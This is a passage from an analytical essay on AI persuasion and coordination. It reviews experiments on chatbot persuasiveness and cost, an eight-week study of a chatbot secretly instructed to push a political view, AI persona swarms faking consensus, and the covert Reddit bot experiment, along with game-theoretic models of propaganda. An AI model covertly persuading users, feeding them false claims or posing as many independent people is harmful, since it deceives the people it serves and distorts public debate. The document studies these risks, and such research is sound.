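Suppose Ann is 90% confident that Bob will choose Red, and she switches to Blue at 80%. A drop of 9.4 points would leave her at 80.6%, just above the switching point, while a drop of 15.9 points would take her to 74.1%, well below it. This is a loose comparison because participants were rating policies and Ann is estimating a probability.

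Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points, but later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a second model pick the most promising of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A manipulator therefore doesn't need the largest models. The best models are also now well ahead of those in this study.

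Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped most, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when told simply to use information. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share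 of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that a model persuades mainly by producing many relevant claims quickly, and that accuracy suffers as a side effect.

### From opinions to actions

An equilibrium depends on what people do, and a change of opinion may not lead to a change of action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated with an AI, the signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first study and 19.7 points higher in the second.

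A condition's effect on opinions was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to win support for a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

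Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. These supporters may have been close to acting, in which case a manipulator would need to change their beliefs very little. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, so these results may not extend to riskier actions.

### How long the effects last

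Several experiments followed up with participants weeks later. The last two rows of the table come from a side experiment in the 2026 field study described below, in which a chatbot promoted the benefits of social media.

| Topic | Time since first measurement | Share of the initial effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| UK policies | One month | 36–42% |
| College fees for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
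| Social media | Three weeks | 58% |
| Social media | About nine weeks | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |

In another experiment, reported by Scientific American, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots moved Americans' preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and many participants still showed the effect a month later.

The fading of persuasion matters less if people change their behaviour before the effect fades and their own experience then sustains the change, as could happen in the Manchester game with the 75% threshold. An effect that lasts a month could be long enough in a game people play every day, but probably not in one they play once a year.

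### The cost of persuading one voter

These experiments paid people to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also estimated the cost of finding an audience. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video or campaign advertisement, whether it said it was human or AI. They then tried to recruit people to talk to it, using advertisements on Meta's social networks and a paid survey panel. Their cost estimates assume that, in the long run, the chatbot persuades one in twenty of the people who talk to it.

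| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with Meta advertisements and a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the chatbot cost only about five cents per conversation. If the text had been free, the estimate in the first row would have fallen from $74 to $73. Cheaper text can therefore do little to lower the price of this kind of persuasion, because almost all the money is spent on attracting people.

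The chatbot's apparent advantage over advertising is also doubtful. To estimate effects outside the experiment, the calculation keeps all of the chatbot's measured effect but only 1% of the advertisement's. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. Their median was 14%, at which the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

Reaching a large audience would be harder still. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a reward, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

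### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side and spread the persuasion over many conversations, without having to recruit users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested this by building their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and other features people expect from commercial products. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

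Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

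Effects in the table are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The comparison groups received no persuasion about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
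| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The hidden campaign's effect on the overall attitude measure was barely distinguishable from zero, and it had no detectable effect on support for the $1,500 payment. Yet basic income should have been an easy topic for persuasion, because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation.

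The open conversation is hard to reconcile with the view that people discount manipulation. Participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but supporters and opponents of basic income both moved towards the side it argued for. By Bayes plausibility, someone who knew the chatbot would argue against her whatever the facts should not expect to move towards its side on average. Perhaps both camps began overconfident and had heard too little from the other side, so a rational listener could have moved as they did. Attitudes also reflect values, which Bayes' rule doesn't govern. Even so, knowing that someone wants to persuade you seems to protect you much less than the theory assumes.

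### Why the hidden campaign did so little

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign, partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade the hidden group. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of that group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Only a third had encountered it after five weeks, when the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Without those additions, reaching the final 60% would have taken about 11 more weeks.

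About half of the people heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who heard it. Incomplete exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of about five must come from what happened after the message reached them.

The hidden arguments were short remarks in conversations about something else, so participants had little reason to think about them. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, hearing the argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, though this comparison was not planned in advance and the groups were not random. Repetition didn't seem to make the arguments more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered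 the most openings heard the arguments 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no larger effect on them.

The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models the service used. Hidden instructions also worked better in the social media experiment, where the researchers paid participants to discuss the topic. A chatbot secretly instructed to defend social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the basic-income campaign.

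A company could raise its chosen topic more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Outsiders could also catch a hidden instruction by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. One change that was easy to notice came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

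The field experiment tested only one issue and one kind of manipulator. A determined company could train a model to persuade, rather than just instruct it to, and could influence which sources it cites. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive information. A shift of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close election. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a manipulator who can generate text for free and has millions of users can change their beliefs at will.

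### Faking a consensus

A manipulator can also reach people by adding comments to something they are already reading, without having to persuade them to start a conversation. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed posts about racial justice, some with two comments underneath, to about a million Facebook users. Adding opposing comments increased further comments, reactions and shares by about 43%. In a companion survey experiment, similar comments made participants' attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organization behind the posts by 7.2%. Real users had written the comments, but a language model could easily write two short comments like these.

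A fake crowd may be even more effective. If several strangers separately tell Ann that Bob is choosing Blue, she has better reason to believe it than if one person repeats it. A manipulator who controls all the strangers' accounts can make one person's claim look like several independent observations.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI makes it much easier to manipulate opinion online. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, vary their wording, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions. One operator could run thousands of them, and their varied behaviour would make them harder to detect than older bots that posted near-identical messages. The personas could spread the same story through communities that rarely talk to each other, making people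 on both sides of a political divide think it has wide support.

Their claims about harm are conditional, and the main historical example is a reason to treat them cautiously. In Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, but the figures also suggest that producing more posts doesn't guarantee a wider audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says the components of such swarms are emerging, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

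Smaller deployments have already happened. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, many tailored to users' apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Reddit later banned them. The experiment shows that a small team can place AI personas in a real community, but persuading individuals in an argument is different from making them think everyone else agrees.

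*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested the effect of agreement more directly. In the study, 127 people discussed factual claims and policy questions in group chats with three AI agents. On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. A lone dissenting agent had the least effect. On policy questions, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

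Consensus could also backfire. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original views more firmly. Some also became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. Participants knew they were talking to AI agents, and all three agents ran on the same model, so their agreement was poor evidence. It still moved opinions, which suggests that people don't adequately correct for a lack of independence. People who mistook AI accounts for humans would presumably correct even less.

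Planted comments can also change which opinion looks most popular. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), participants saw comments of unknown origin promoting one opinion. When that was the second most popular opinion, it overtook the leading one in 70% of cases. In a coordination game, such a reversal could help a manipulator more than a slightly larger average shift, because people who want to match the majority have a reason to adopt the new leading opinion.

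AI agents can affect coordination even when nobody is using them to deceive. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents into groups. Members described the same abstract shape every round to a randomly chosen partner, then saw their partner's description and a score for how closely the two matched. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions had become.

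| Share of AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group agree, mostly on descriptions that came from people, such as a sitting rabbit. A larger minority of agents reduced agreement. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, agreement recovered, but people adopted the agents' descriptions, which listed shapes such as triangles and squares. At a one-third share, telling agents to stick to their own descriptions gave them more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions but reduced agreement by a further 10%. A manipulator who controls a minority of personas may therefore find it easier to break up an existing convention than to establish a new one. The groups were small, though, with only three agents in the 12.5% condition, and the exact shares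 probably depend on the task and the model.

### Beliefs about what others believe

The results on fragile equilibria concern higher-order beliefs, which most experiments on persuasion don't measure. The clearest evidence on second-order beliefs comes from work on misinformation in general. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports experiments with 6,273 Americans in which seeing a false claim increased people's belief that others accepted it as much as it increased their own belief in it. Tips on judging media, and information about social norms, reduced both kinds of belief by similar amounts. People also overestimated how many others believed false claims, but not how many believed true ones.

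One lie about the world can therefore also change what people think others believe, even if it doesn't mention other people. Ann may hear a rumour that the organizers won't pay out for Red, which she knows is false, and still choose Blue because she expects Bob to believe it.

Some survey evidence suggests that worrying about other people's gullibility can itself reduce satisfaction with democracy. Northwestern University's *new research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes an eight-wave survey around the 2020 American election. When people thought misinformation was more widespread or more persuasive to others, they were less satisfied with how democracy worked. This is a correlation, and people already unhappy with democracy may be more likely to think that others have been fooled.

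Velez and colleagues' social media experiment includes one measure of how AI persuasion affects beliefs about what others believe. Participants rated whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. The chatbot that defended social media lowered these ratings by 0.19 standard deviations, about as much as it lowered participants' own belief that heavy use harms young people. Eight weeks later, the effect on beliefs about scientists was still 0.11, while the effect on participants' own belief had fallen to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference between 0.11 and 0.07 is too small to show that the effect on beliefs about others lasts longer. The question was also about experts, whereas a player in a coordination game needs to know what the other players think.

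*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) comes closer to that situation. People and AI agents in a network read their neighbours' opinions, then revised their own answers to reflect what those neighbours would likely agree with. The task draws on people's beliefs about others, but the experiment doesn't measure those beliefs separately from their answers.

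None of these experiments measured third-order beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks she believes, or whether a fact was common p-belief. The AI persuasion experiments also didn't ask participants how many other people they thought the AI had persuaded. In the Red–Blue game, people could abandon Red even if a campaign had persuaded hardly anyone, if they greatly overestimated how many others it had persuaded.

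## Do rival manipulators cancel out, and can shared expectations hold?

In nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion, only one side tried to persuade the audience. Outside those experiments, someone who pays to convince Ann that Bob will choose Blue may face a rival who pays to convince her that he will choose Red. If persuasion is cheap for both of them, their efforts might cancel out, or Ann might learn the truth from hearing both sides. The outcome depends heavily on whether the rivals have to produce evidence.

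### Rivals who must produce evidence

The prosecutor won convictions in 60% of cases with an investigation that left the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt in those cases. Suppose a defence lawyer can order tests too. When the prosecutor's evidence brings the judge to 50%, she is about to convict, but half of these defendants are innocent, so the lawyer gains from a further test that reveals the truth. If the evidence leaves her at 20%, she is about to acquit, and the prosecutor gains from such a test. Whenever she is uncertain, one of the two wants her to learn more, so she ends up certain and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

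*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies contests like this one. In the model, manipulators choose tests publicly, see the results privately and then make verifiable statements about them. More competition tends to increase the information they reveal. Each manipulator can run any test, including one whose result is closely correlated with a rival's. The defence lawyer needs this freedom because he has to re-examine exactly the defendants the prosecutor's investigation incriminated.

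The rivals must also want different things. If the second manipulator were another prosecutor, neither prosecutor would want to add anything once the judge was 50% sure, and she could still convict 60% of defendants.

Sellers compete in another way, since each wants the buyer to choose his own product. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, and reveals everything when there are infinitely many. Suppose every product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer picks the one she thinks most likely to be good. Solving for the equilibrium with two sellers shows that neither ever fully proves his product good. With three, a seller whose product is good proves it about 76% of the time, because a product that only looks promising is more likely to lose to one of the others.

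*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) offers some laboratory support. It compared one manipulator with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other, and found that the two revealed more in total. The single manipulators used noisy signals and listeners followed their suggestions, which is closer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory than what Fréchette and colleagues observed.

Competition may help listeners much less when rivals can make claims without evidence, as the growing exaggeration in Minozzi and Woon's experiment suggests. It also does little for people who hear only one side. A newspaper whose readers have strong opinions may sell more copies by confirming those opinions than by correcting them, so readers have to follow papers on both sides to benefit.

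### Elites that shape public opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models the manipulators as political elites that pay to change the share of the public supporting a policy. The model leaves out evidence. In each period, the ruling elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change with circumstances. The elite can enact a policy if at least half the public supports it. Larger shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more, and opinion stays where the elite leaves it.

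Suppose getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite in each of two periods, and shifting the opinion of a share x of the public costs it kx², with k = 10. At the start, 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants now, but the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second period. If it does nothing now and later changes its mind, it will have to cut support by 20 points, to 50%, at a cost of 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, so its expected cost is 0.2. If it instead lowers support to about 63% now, the cost is about 0.04 immediately and an expected 0.09 later. The total is about 0.13, so the elite does better by weakening support for the policy it currently wants.

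Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion stays there once it is evenly split. The elite benefits from a divided public because it can win a majority with little effort for whatever it wants next.

Now suppose two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. With k at 10, the second elite will overturn a majority if that takes a shift in opinion of less than about 32 points. The first elite's best choice is to raise support from 70% to 82%, just enough to keep its rival from overturning the majority. Kunievsky calls this position a "semi-lock". Raising support this far costs the first elite about 0.14 and gives it an even chance that the locked-in policy will be the one it wants next period, which is worth 0.5.

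The table shows how the best first move changes as persuasion gets cheaper, starting from 70% support.

| Cost of persuasion (k) | Support chosen by a single elite | Support chosen by the first of two rival elites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 63% | 82% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 70% |

At the highest cost, the majority is too expensive for a rival to overturn. As costs fall, the first elite has to build a larger majority to keep it safe. When k reaches 3, a rival would pay to overturn even a unanimous public, so the first elite saves its money. Kunievsky's simulations of a much longer contest also show that large majorities can last when costs are high, but that opinion drifts to an even split when costs are low, because neither elite can lock in a majority and both want opinion to be easy to move. Falling costs could therefore first make the public more united and then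 divide it.

For a single elite, Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split. The table only partly supports this, because lowering k from 100 to 10 makes intervention worthwhile but lowering it further changes nothing. Kunievsky's proof holds constant the value the elite places on each future level of support. But if persuasion will also be cheap tomorrow, the elite has less reason to prepare today for tomorrow's changes. In this example, once k reaches 10, that exactly offsets the effect of cheaper persuasion today.

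The model measures polarization only by how evenly opinion divides on one question, so mild disagreement and hatred can score the same. Its citizens are also passive and don't consider who is trying to persuade them. Real persuasion may still be far from the model's low-cost cases, given how little Velez and colleagues' hidden campaign achieved. Still, the rivals in the model don't cancel out. With k at 10, their contest leaves opinion 12 points from where it started, and the first elite moves it in the opposite direction from an elite with no rival.

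### When citizens depend on each other

In Kunievsky's model, citizens don't care what other citizens think, but many institutions last only because people expect others to support them. Depositors leave their money in a bank if they think others will, and citizens who dislike a government may stay at home if they expect few others to protest.

*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) uses a standard model of such situations. A regime has strength θ and falls if the share of citizens who attack it is at least θ. A citizen who attacks loses c, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and the regime falls, and one in which nobody attacks and it survives.

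In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that such a game can have only one equilibrium when players have slightly different private information. These models are called global games. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used one to study speculative attacks on currencies.

Suppose each citizen receives a private signal equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before receiving it, citizens consider every value of θ equally likely. Those with very low signals are almost sure that the regime will fall by itself, so they attack. Citizens with slightly higher signals expect them to attack, so they attack too. Citizens with very high signals stay at home, and the same reasoning leads those with slightly lower signals to stay at home too. The two chains of reasoning meet at one cutoff, x*. Citizens attack if their signals are below x*,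 and the regime falls if its strength is at or below a threshold θ*.

To find θ*, we need two conditions. First, a citizen whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so she must think the regime will fall with probability c. Second, when θ = θ*, the share of citizens who attack must equal θ*.

The errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The probability that θ is below θ*, for someone with the signal x*, therefore equals the probability that a citizen's signal is above x* when the regime's strength is θ*. Both are Φ((θ* − x*)/σ), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The first probability is c, so at the threshold a share c of citizens stays at home and the rest attack. Hence

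θ* = 1 − c.

If attacking costs 0.4, the regime falls when its strength is 0.6 or less. The citizen at the cutoff considers every possible size of attack equally likely, which is the same belief that selects the robust equilibrium in symmetric coordination games with two actions. Because σ no longer appears in the formula, giving every citizen more accurate private information doesn't change which regimes fall. But if a manipulator convinces everyone that attacking costs 0.5, regimes with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6 will survive instead of falling.

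A few committed protesters can have some effect beyond their own numbers, because other citizens know about them and become bolder. If a share α always attacks, the threshold becomes 1 − c + αc. With c at 0.4, raising α from 0 to 10% raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64.

### A regime that biases the signals

Suppose the regime can secretly add 0.1 to every citizen's signal, and citizens take their signals at face value. They use the same cutoff as before, but fewer receive signals below it. The table shows the effect when c is 0.4.

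| Standard deviation of the errors (σ) | Threshold without propaganda | Threshold with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The same exaggeration saves more regimes when the underlying signals are accurate. Accurate signals are close together, so a small shift moves many citizens across the cutoff at once.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) studies citizens who know that the regime may be exaggerating its strength. If every regime exaggerated by the same amount, citizens could subtract that amount, as the listener does in signal jamming. But a regime's gain from exaggerating depends on its actual strength, which only the regime knows, so citizens don't know how much to subtract. Edmond proves that this game also has a single equilibrium.

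His most useful result compares better information with more plentiful information. If the number of signals stays the same and each becomes sufficiently precise, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. If citizens instead get more signals, and manipulation takes more of the regime's resources as the total information grows, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless it has strong economies of scale in controlling information.

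On this account, a regime could benefit from capturing a few excellent newspapers, but capturing many independent ones would be expensive. An AI system that could cheaply supply slanted stories to all of them might create the economies of scale that Edmond describes. However, writing the text is only part of the cost of controlling a newspaper, just as it was only a small part of the cost of persuading voters.

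Edmond's regime has no rival, so Lukyanov and Makhmudova add an opposition leader who can lower the signals that the regime raises. If both made the same effort, citizens would see what they would have seen without propaganda. In equilibrium, neither side makes any effort when the regime is very strong or very weak, because the outcome is already settled. But when the regime is close to collapse, it stops producing propaganda while the opposition continues, so the two biases don't cancel. The opposition makes more effort when it has more to gain relative to its costs and when citizens' signals are more precise.

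This imbalance comes from an assumption about payoffs. A regime that survives receives its strength minus the size of the attack. That difference is zero at the tipping point, so a regime that barely survives gains nothing. The opposition receives a fixed prize if the regime falls. A ruler who expected to go to prison after losing power would presumably fight harder. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also assume that citizens never suspect any bias, which they acknowledge may overstate the power of propaganda.

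### Shared knowledge in democracies and autocracies

Elections depend on expectations in a similar way. A president who loses and refuses to leave can be stopped if enough officials and citizens resist, but resisting is risky and makes sense for each of them only if others do it too. They need to know who won and expect others to agree.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier built an argument on this kind of dependence in *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018). They ask why the same disinformation methods seem to stabilize Russia and destabilize the United States. They distinguish common political knowledge, on which people broadly agree, from contested political knowledge, on which they don't. Common political knowledge is a looser concept than common knowledge in game theory, because people can broadly agree without knowing that others agree.

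| | What people need to agree on | What can remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | How elections work, who the parties are and what they stand for | Who will govern next, and which policies are best |
| Stable autocracy | Who is in charge, and what the rulers want | Who the regime's opponents are, and how much support they have |

An autocracy benefits if people can't tell how many others oppose it. Before the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, Tunisia's government required everyone to support it in public, so people who hated it couldn't see how many others did too. Facebook let them find out, and after an incident sparked a protest, it helped them organize mass demonstrations. In the uprising game, this corresponds to players learning about each other as well as about the regime.

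Democracies have the opposite weakness. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), Farrell and Schneier argue that a manipulator can "flood" public debate until people no longer know who the political actors are or how much support they have. The manipulator doesn't need to convince anyone of a particular story. If citizens can't tell real people from fake ones, they can't tell how many others would defend an election result. AI personas that can imitate a crowd seem well suited to this.

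Farrell and Schneier want governments to strengthen public confidence in democratic institutions, make political funding more transparent, and treat attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. A response in Boston Review (2019) finds it useful to treat distrust as a security problem, but objects that Farrell and Schneier undervalue the American tradition of anonymous speech and overlook weaknesses that opponents of democracy have already exploited. The first objection matters for any defence against fake crowds, because requiring every speaker to prove their identity would also silence some real people. Farrell and Schneier don't want to exclude foreigners from debate, since American decisions affect billions of people who cannot vote in American elections.

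Defensive measures can also do damage. *Defending Democracies Against Information Attacks* points out that policymakers have to consider how efforts to protect a system affect what the public believes about it. A government that announces urgent repairs to its voting machines may convince people that earlier counts were unsafe.

The theory has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence. The null results described earlier for Russia's 2016 Twitter operation don't settle the matter, because they concerned opinions and turnout, not what people thought others believed. American opinion polls offer stronger evidence that shared belief in a vote count can break down. After the 2020 presidential election, most Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. Their confidence in the count rose sharply after Donald Trump won in 2024.

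These polls fit the warning about insiders better than that of a foreign flood, because the losing candidate himself was telling supporters that the election had been stolen. The quick recovery also suggests that these answers depend heavily on who won. Biden still took office in 2021, after a riot at the Capitol, even though tens of millions of people rejected the result. An election result can evidently survive widespread public disagreement if enough officials expect each other to uphold it.

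### Public and private channels

We can also use the uprising game to compare public messages with private ones. Suppose attacking subtracts 0.5 from a citizen's payoff, and citizens' private signals have a standard error of 0.1. Every citizen also sees a public report of the regime's strength, with a standard error of 0.25, and everyone knows that everyone has seen it.

A citizen weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Let β be the precision of a private signal (100 here), a the precision of the report (16), and z the strength given in the report. Because attacking costs 0.5, a citizen at the cutoff must think the regime equally likely to fall or survive, so her best estimate of its strength must be θ*. Combining this with the condition that the share attacking equals θ* gives

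a(θ* − z) = √β · Φ⁻¹(θ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the report gives a strength of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows what happens when a manipulator adds 0.1 to one source or the other and nobody suspects it.

| What the manipulator changes | Threshold below which the regime falls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Every private signal | 0.42 |
| The public report | 0.34 |

Falsifying the report has twice the effect of falsifying every private signal, even though the report is much less precise. Each citizen knows that everyone else has seen the same figure, so it changes what she expects them to do as well as what she believes about the regime.

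The equation has a single solution for every value of z only if a is at most about 2.5√β, which with these private signals means that the report's standard error must be at least about 0.2. If the report were as precise as a private signal and again gave a strength of 0.5, the equation would have three solutions, with thresholds close to 0, at 0.5 and close to 1. Citizens could then bring down almost any regime vulnerable to attack, or tolerate almost any, depending on what they expected of each other. A reliable public report therefore lets citizens coordinate on the outcome they prefer, but doesn't ensure that they will.

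This limits what private corrections can do. Sending accurate facts to each citizen separately would reduce σ, but the threshold would stay at 1 − c without a public report. People who get their news from personal conversations with a chatbot are in a similar position, because they don't know what others have heard. Private measures can still help, since the tips on judging media described earlier also corrected beliefs about what others believed.

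A public channel works only if people trust it, and its influence makes it an attractive target for manipulators. Giving rivals joint control can help protect it, as when observers from opposing parties watch the same vote count, because each side would gain from exposing a fraud by the other. A losing candidate's public concession is especially credible because the candidate had the most to gain from disputing the result. Supporters of both sides hear it and know that the others have heard it too.
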